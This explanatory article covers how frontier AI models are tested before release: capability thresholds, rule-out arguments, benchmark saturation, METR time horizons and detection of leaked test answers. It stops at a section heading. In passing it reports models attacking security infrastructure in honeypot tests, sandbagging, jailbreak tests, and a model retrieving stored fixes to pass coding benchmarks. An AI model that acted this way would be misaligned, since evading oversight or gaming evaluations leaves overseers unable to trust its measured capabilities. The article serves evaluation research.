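# Static benchmarks and adaptive capability testing of frontier AI models before release

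## What a test must show before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before a company releases one, its staff and sometimes outside testers check whether the model could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. Much of this checking relies on static benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that stay the same, and are scored the same way, for every model. A low score on a benchmark of dangerous skills is treated as a reason to release the model. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from early 2025, described this reasoning as safety through incompetence. The reasoning worked for a while because models did badly on most such tests.

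### How a test produces a score

A test needs tasks, a setting in which the model attempts them, and a rule for marking. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because a program can compare each answer with the key, and the score is the share that match. Open-ended questions give testers more information but are harder to mark. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* how it marks them. Domain experts write a rubric of what a correct answer contains, a language model marks the answers against it, and staff calibrate this automatic marker with scores from human experts. To test hacking skills, the institute uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must retrieve a piece of hidden text from a target computer system.

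A score of 60% means little without a comparison, so testers collect baselines from human experts, novices or earlier models. But experts with internet access and plenty of time will do better than experts with neither, and the same model can score above or below "expert level" depending on whom the testers recruited.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance. Once a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also reaches it by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

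Anthropic applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied the model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to make novel weapons.

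None of this wording contains a number, so somebody has to decide which test results would count as meeting it. The AI Security Institute has a longer-term ambition to decide this in advance for every threshold. Anthropic sets scores that indicate "notable" capability on particular tests, such as the average expert score on a virology quiz, but passing one does not by itself put a model over the threshold. A rule-out is the conclusion from such results that a model is below a capability threshold.

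### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Safeguards prevent users from getting at the capability. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and limiting who gets access.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives figures on all of these for one model. To measure capability, OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Worried that the model had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. To measure propensity, OpenAI built "honeypots", extremely hard tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56%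 of the tests and Astra in none. To measure safeguards, OpenAI used a set of jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The honeypot result is good news about Astra's conduct, but it does not show whether Astra can write an attack for a person who wants one. The refusal rate does not show that it can't, either. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An ordinary user can therefore get very different help from the two, although their capability is identical.

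### The rule-out argument

Written out in full, the case for releasing a model on the strength of a low score has three premises.

1. The model scored low on a test of the dangerous ability.
2. A model that scores low on this test lacks the ability.
3. A model without the ability cannot cause the harm, or help anyone else to cause it.

If all of them hold, the model is safe to release with respect to that harm. The literature on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) calls this an inability argument. It applies to the model with every safeguard removed.

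Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. From this they derive proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills, and test the model on them. The argument ultimately rests on the results of these tests, such as a score no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice's on a set of flaw-finding tasks.

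Each step from that result to a conclusion about risk depends on a further assumption. A poor result on the exercises shows that the model lacks real skill only if the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks. That lack of skill shows that the model poses no unacceptable risk only if the testers picked the easiest routes to harm, so that a model that fails at those would also fail at harder ones. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance. For those, their template relies on monitoring after release.

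*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adds further conditions. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after extra training on them, and it must stay incapable as it learns or as developers modify it during deployment. The red team, the testers who play the attackers, must also be about as good as real users at thinking up harmful strategies. These conditions are hard to meet with a benchmark score. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) but decline to claim that a case of this form would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

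Sometimes a model scores too high for its developer to rule out a dangerous capability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the case for release on strengthened protections. A company can therefore release a model without ruling out a dangerous capability, but it then has to show that its safeguards hold, which is a different claim and needs different tests.

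### Why success and failure weigh differently

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. They cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better surrounding software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

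Even the lower bound is uncertain. A model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same source, but that score may not predict how well it would do in a real attack, where the tasks can differ. Real conditions may also allow approaches that the testers never tried.

Barnett and Thiergart regard the missing upper bound as a fundamental limit of testing by observed behaviour. For misuse by people, though, they concede that testers only have to find more of what a model can do than any attacker will. That standard is hard to meet, and they think current testing falls short of it, but testers could in principle meet it, especially if they can retrain the model and attackers cannot. If the worry is a model acting on its own, no attacker's skill limits what testers must find, and the model may use abilities that no tester drew out.

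A little probability shows how much a failure is worth. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model is over the threshold, and let m be the test's miss rate: the chance that a model over the threshold would nonetheless score low. Suppose for simplicity that a model below the threshold always scores low. After a low score, the chance that the model is over the threshold is

m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

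If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing (p) and the test misses half of dangerous models (m = 50%), a low score reduces that chance only to about 11%. If the test misses 5% of them, a low score reduces it to about 1.2%. How much a low score reduces the chance therefore depends mostly on m.

To certify a model, rather than just report that they found no dangerous ability, testers would have to show that their search was good enough to have found one if it was there, and estimate how often such a search fails. To estimate that failure rate directly, they would need models they already knew to be dangerous. In biology, they cannot confirm the danger by letting the harm occur. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that such tests can measure only intermediate factors, such as whether a model supplies relevant information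 or shortens planning in a hypothetical scenario. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it later judged the science too young for independent tests to serve as certification.

### Types of assessment

Developers put more effort into testing some models than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Each supports a rule-out in a different way.

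A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one already tested. If a small new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer earlier judged safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is also safe without them. Testers can make this comparison within days using automated benchmarks. The inference is reasonable when both models are far from the threshold for requiring safeguards. Near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful increase in real ability, and a new skill such as operating a computer may matter even if the model's scores are unremarkable.

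In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for an ability without which the harm could not happen. For example, experts might believe that novices who want a biological weapon would get stuck at hands-on laboratory work. Testers then check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model cannot, the obstacle remains. The assessment can mislead if experts choose the wrong obstacle, since a model that cannot help with that one may help in some way nobody tested. Two models with complementary strengths may also get past an obstacle that stops each of them alone.

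In a threat simulation assessment, testers act out a large part of the scenario with safe substitutes. They might give one group of biology novices the model and another group only ordinary online resources, set both a harmless task that resembles work on a pathogen, and compare how many in each group succeed. This is the most direct evidence of the three and by far the most expensive. If the groups are too small, the test can miss a real difference. It can also exaggerate the danger, because testers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

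### Which way a flawed test errs

Most flaws in a test bias the result in a known direction rather than just adding noise. When a test is meant to rule out danger, the harmful bias is the one that makes a dangerous model look weak or well guarded.

| Flaw | Effect on the result | Consequence for a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked into training data | Capability score rises | Model looks more capable than it is; errs towards caution |
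| Prompts from a refusal test leaked into training data | Refusal rate rises | Model looks safer than it is |
| Wrong answer keys or unanswerable questions | Capability score falls | Hides ability |
| Weak elicitation (poor prompts, few tools, little computing) | Capability score falls | Hides ability |
| Refusals counted as wrong answers | Capability score falls | Hides ability |
| Sandbagging (the model underperforms deliberately) | Capability score falls | Hides ability |
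| Practice on the same tasks that testers later score | Capability score rises | Errs towards caution |

Leaked answers can lead testers to underestimate a new model's risk in one case, when they have inflated the older model's score in a relative assessment but not the newer one's. The new model then looks weaker than its predecessor when it is not. Faulty marking can make scores too low or too high, even within one test. Anthropic found that the automatic scoring in one test of evading DNA-synthesis screening could reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically, and it plans to retire the test.

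### A score just below the experts

Suppose a company gives its new model a biology quiz of 200 multiple-choice questions, on which human experts average 78%. The model gets 148 right, or 74%. In a draft of the release document, the company writes that the model performs below expert level and so cannot help anyone make a weapon.

Unless the answers leaked, the model can answer about three quarters of questions like these correctly, which probably puts it well above a novice. The four-point gap between the model and the experts is much less certain. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, sampling error alone is about six points either way. Suppose also that the model refused ten questions and the marking program counted them as wrong. If a version of the model without refusal training answered eight of them correctly, the score would rise to 156 out of 200, exactly the experts'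 average.

Even if the gap were firm, the conclusion about weapons would not follow. The Frontier Model Forum does treat expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but in the case it describes, a novice with the model's help performs *well* below experts on key technical tasks. It also states the assumption behind this threshold, that novices who remain far short of experts do not pose enough risk to matter. The quiz did not test novices. It covered recall and some reasoning, but not laboratory work, planning or the patience to troubleshoot a failed experiment. A score of 30% would have been far better evidence if refusals had been removed and a serious effort had been made to raise it, though still only about the knowledge that the quiz covers.

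Scoring above experts on a test does not by itself establish which risk threshold a model has crossed. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology quiz where experts averaged 0.221. Based on this and other results, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards. It still ruled out CB-2, mainly because expert red-teamers found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic called its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for the decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model is probably below CB-2 but found the evidence weak. The human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the conclusion.

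## Checking whether a static benchmark can still measure the model

A benchmark can show an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of its tasks. As models improve, they fail fewer of them. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish those models from each other or show an upper limit on their ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that two models can both score 0% or both score 100% on a benchmark even when one is far better than the other. A benchmark can compare models only while their scores are somewhere in between, and models improve so quickly that they don't stay there long.

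### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models' scores are too small to be statistically meaningful and those scores are approaching the highest that models can reach in practice. That ceiling may be below 100%, for example if some of the answer keys are wrong. If the top models cluster well below the ceiling, Akhtar and Reuel call this stagnation. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model scores clearly above the cluster.

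Their saturation index compares the spread among the top models' scores with the estimated measurement error. Suppose five leading models score between 90% and 94% on a benchmark of 200 questions. The standard error of a score of 92% is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.7 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by five. The four-point gap between the best and worst of the five models may therefore be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the same gap would be clear evidence of a real difference. An evaluator can't judge saturation without knowing how many questions produced the scores.

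Akhtar and Reuel applied the index to 60 text benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports, and 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. Neither keeping the test questions private nor making them open-ended instead of multiple-choice prevented saturation. Secrecy only stops a model from learning the answers in advance, so a better model can still work them out. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but only because they were newer.

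The index is relative to the models compared, so a benchmark that is useless for frontier models may still work for small ones. It measures only whether a benchmark still separates the top models. Ruling out a capability requires an upper limit on one model's ability, and a benchmark can stop providing that limit while it still ranks models well.

### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has documented this loss in detail for its own tests. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This time measures how hard the tasks are. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

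To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

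The model then attempts each task several times. It works in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the marking instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of completing it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

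The fit produces two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is one half. The second, β, sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For example, a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. It fails one in five tasks of that length, but it should still complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. Because a model can succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon, a 12-hour horizon would provide little reassurance if a single success at a 24-hour task could do severe harm.

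A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the upper bound fails before the ranking

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier set. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

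The added long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise. The upper end of its confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old set and 2.3 times on the new one. But the next model was soon too capable for the new set to measure as precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

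| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The first three rows are from January, before METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent estimates by up to 20%. That error is too small to explain the last column. The lower end of the interval stays within about a factor of two of the estimate in every row, but the upper end rises far above it once a model nears the end of the task set.

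Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. Opus 4.5 would be clearly below the threshold. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is also far below it, but its interval extends well past 40 hours, so the test could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

For example, under this curve, if all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6 would complete about 56% of them. A model with twice the horizon would complete about 66%, or only three more tasks. Sampling error on 31 tasks is about nine percentage points, so it would be hard to tell the two models apart. To do so, testers would need many more tasks, or tasks long enough that the weaker model usually fails.

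The problem is even clearer when a model passes everything. Suppose it attempts five long tasks once each and passes all five. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of five passes is p⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 55% of the time. They get no useful upper bound, because a model that never fails would produce the same result. Since 55% is more than half, they also learn that the 50% horizon is at least as long as these tasks, but it could be slightly longer or ten times longer. If the model had failed all five, the same calculation would have put its success rate below 45%, giving the horizon an upper limit. Repeating the same five tasks adds little, since a model that can do a task once will often do it again.

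A benchmark can rank models reliably for longer than it can set an upper bound on one model's capability, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the set contains unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but their order may not change. An upper bound for one model, though, includes the whole error. A model that passes 28 of the 31 long tasks is probably better than one that passes 18, even though its three failures may be weak evidence of its limits.

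The dataset contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

The next attempt to set an upper limit failed. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to find this limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not bound its abilities with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement may well be right, but the benchmark score did not establish it. METR drew on the trend across earlier models,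 a small amount of information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it saw during testing, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

Saturation is a serious problem for ruling out a capability, because new benchmarks take time to build and models may saturate them before they are finished. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's tests for automated AI research, and the company turned to a survey of its own researchers. Harder tasks would again show for a while that a model is below the capability threshold, provided it really is.

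### How far the numbers depend on the method

As a model nears the end of the task set, its estimated horizon depends more on which curve is fitted to its results. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives, and the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, and many gave higher 80% horizons.

The standard curve can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model's record improves. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping gently, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without the easy failures, the curve could fall more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. When METR tested the alternatives on groups of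 tasks left out of the fitting, a version that gives every model the same slope predicted best.

A few tasks can also change the result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in results from so few tasks. Leaked answers could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

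The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times are probably shorter than estimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this would make the best models' horizons too long. To estimate the size of this error, METR added extra noise to the data, measured the effect and extrapolated back to data with no noise. The result suggested reducing frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

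Another error may work in the opposite direction, because METR averages only successful human attempts and leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

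The trend is much more stable. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. This doesn't hold if the error grows with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data.

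A change in the tasks can affect the trend too. On METR's original set, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a developer predicting when a model will cross a threshold has to consider the choice of tasks as well as the fitted line.

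Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question a more basic assumption. METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Written in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, METR's formula is a straight line in the logarithm of t. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, called a spline, that all the models share:

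log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t).

Here α is the model's ability, β is now the same for every model, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They fitted f to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks there that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

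Their second model uses item response theory, which places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. It lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks. The new estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they argue that the figure in hours should come with a second plot showing how well human time tracks difficulty for AI on the tasks in question. This matters most when testers add longer tasks, because the relationship may not stay linear there.

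Horizons also differ between subjects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve of a different shape. The two ranked the models very similarly but agreed only roughly on the horizons. The study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, which depends on the human baseline and the kind of task. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore can't be applied to a threshold for biological weapons.

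### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review coverage, the update added tasks far longer than any in the original set, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that could speed up AI research itself.

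It also added tasks that call for judgement, where the models did worse. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Such training is harder for work like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

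These results suggest where testers can look for an upper limit on capability once models have mastered the tidier tasks. A model that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one probably can't run a research programme alone. But the limit applies only to harms that need such judgement. It is often easy to verify whether an attacker has broken into a computer system, and such attacks resemble the tasks on which models are improving fastest.

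Some critics think time horizons already exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those horizons were projected from another capability index, not measured by METR, so the gap partly reflects the extrapolation. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its human completion times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an employee who knows the project.

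If Naam is right, a long horizon is weak evidence that a model can replace a researcher. But that doesn't justify dividing every horizon by 33 and treating the result as a safe upper bound, because the ratio comes from ordinary research work at two companies, and an attacker can choose the tasks that suit the model best.

### Biology tests that still discriminate

The best evidence that static tests can still measure new models comes from biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined tests of knowledge and skills that can serve both medicine and weapons. They used item response theory to check how well individual tasks still detect abilities that new models have and older ones lacked. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones still separated the models.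 Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that could, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

A total score can hide a set of questions that still distinguish between models. If every recent model answers the same 160 questions correctly on a 200-question benchmark, an older model that also gets 10 of the other 40 right scores 85%, and a new model that gets 18 of them right scores 89%. The score on those 40 questions has risen from 25% to 45%, but someone reading only the totals might conclude that the benchmark is nearly saturated and that the new model is much like the old one. Akhtar and Reuel recommend reporting results by sub-skill for a similar reason.

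Evaluators have to pick out the hard questions using earlier models' results, before they test the new model. If they choose the questions that the new model happened to fail, they will make it look weaker than it is. Keeping only the hard questions also makes the test much smaller. With 40 questions, the standard error of a score of 45% is about eight percentage points, so the test can detect a large improvement but not a small one.

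RAND's finding is a good reason to keep using old biology benchmarks, especially for comparing a new model with its predecessor. It is weaker support for using them to rule out dangerous capability, because the link between the difficult tasks and real harm is still theoretical and models are improving on those tasks. If a new model fails nearly all of the difficult tasks despite a serious effort to help it succeed, the developer has some evidence of an upper limit on its capability. A model that passes half of them has clearly improved, and its remaining failures can support a rule-out only if the failed tasks require something an attacker would need.

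## Checking for leaked answers and faulty questions

A test result is evidence of a model's ability only if the model worked out the answers it got right and had a fair chance at the ones it got wrong. Contamination, a model's exposure to a test's questions or answers, breaks the first condition. Faulty questions and faulty marking break the second and sometimes also the first.

### How answers reach a model

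Many benchmarks are built from material that was already public. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding tests, asks a model to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects, where the original fixes are also public. MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. When Anthropic searched the training data of Claude Mythos Preview for MMMU-Pro's images, it found a large fraction of them and left the benchmark out of the model's system card.

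Copies of the finished test can also get into training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3 (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, there word for word, even though the Olmo team had filtered the data. The team had also reported ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error.

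Even after a test is deleted from the training data, related material can still lead a model to the right answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points to paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data.

A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leak. In the mildest, the search results include pages about the benchmark, such as those on a site that hosts datasets. In the second, the model opens a page with the question or its source passage but no answer. In the worst, the page has both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent they studied most closely found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions.

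They report that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, which matches a gap in the agent's scores on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent got 24.8% of all 149 right, but 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches found no sign of a benchmark. A four-point gap is within sampling error for so few questions. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, so copied answers could account for at most two of the four points.

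In coding tests, the test environment may already contain the answer, because a project's stored history can include the later fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the SWE-bench coding test. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

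### Text overlap

Developers usually start by searching the training data for text that matches the test, ideally before training, so that they can delete it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed any document with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tasks, it compared every run of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed documents that overlapped with a test by more than 40%.

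Documents with unusual formatting can get past these filters. Anthropic found rephrased questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still in the data, along with official solutions and model-generated answers. One sign of the leak was an answer that did not follow from the model's working. The question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model mistakenly calculated the fraction as 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but then wrote the correct answer, 237. A marking program that checks only the final answer would mark this correct.

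Overlap searches are much worse at finding paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test question but so similar in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A program compared texts by meaning, and a language model judged the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming tests. They then ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. The combined filters removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

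To measure the effect of such duplicates, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. At a more realistic rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training items, scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows that contamination at that rate could raise scores but doesn't show that it has inflated Olmo's MuSR score.

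### Canary strings

Benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the string and exclude the files that contain it. It also fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. Anthropic recommends also adding canary strings to models' responses to test questions, because the responses can contain the answers.

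The string can also reveal a leak after training, because a model that reproduces it has probably seen the files. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has the same 28-character string in its public files and on every unpublished task. Its makers search a model's output for the exact string, then for near matches in case the model reproduces it imperfectly. They reason that if the model's developers never had access to the public files, a match must mean the private tasks leaked. But outsiders can rarely know what a developer's web crawler collected. A separate string for the private tasks would avoid this problem.

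A model that does not reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions. Someone may have removed the string from the copy used in training, or the model may have learned the questions without memorising the string.

### Recall probes

An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data can question the model to find out what it has memorized. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it selected from SWE-bench in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task description and the original fix, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model rated how much memorized material the answers revealed. Another check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not supplied too much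 of the answer itself.

All three models recalled the original fix or the task's wording for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the description. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number. This is firm evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so the evidence does not show how many tasks leaked or how much the leaks raised scores.

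Evaluators can also estimate recall by removing the tools that a test requires. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find hard-to-find facts on the web, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and 24.0% with no tools or extended thinking. Some of the long answers it gave without tools showed deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy of its short answers a better upper bound on memorisation. Even so, partial recall of an answer might improve a model's score with search by guiding its queries.

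### Fresh look-alike tests

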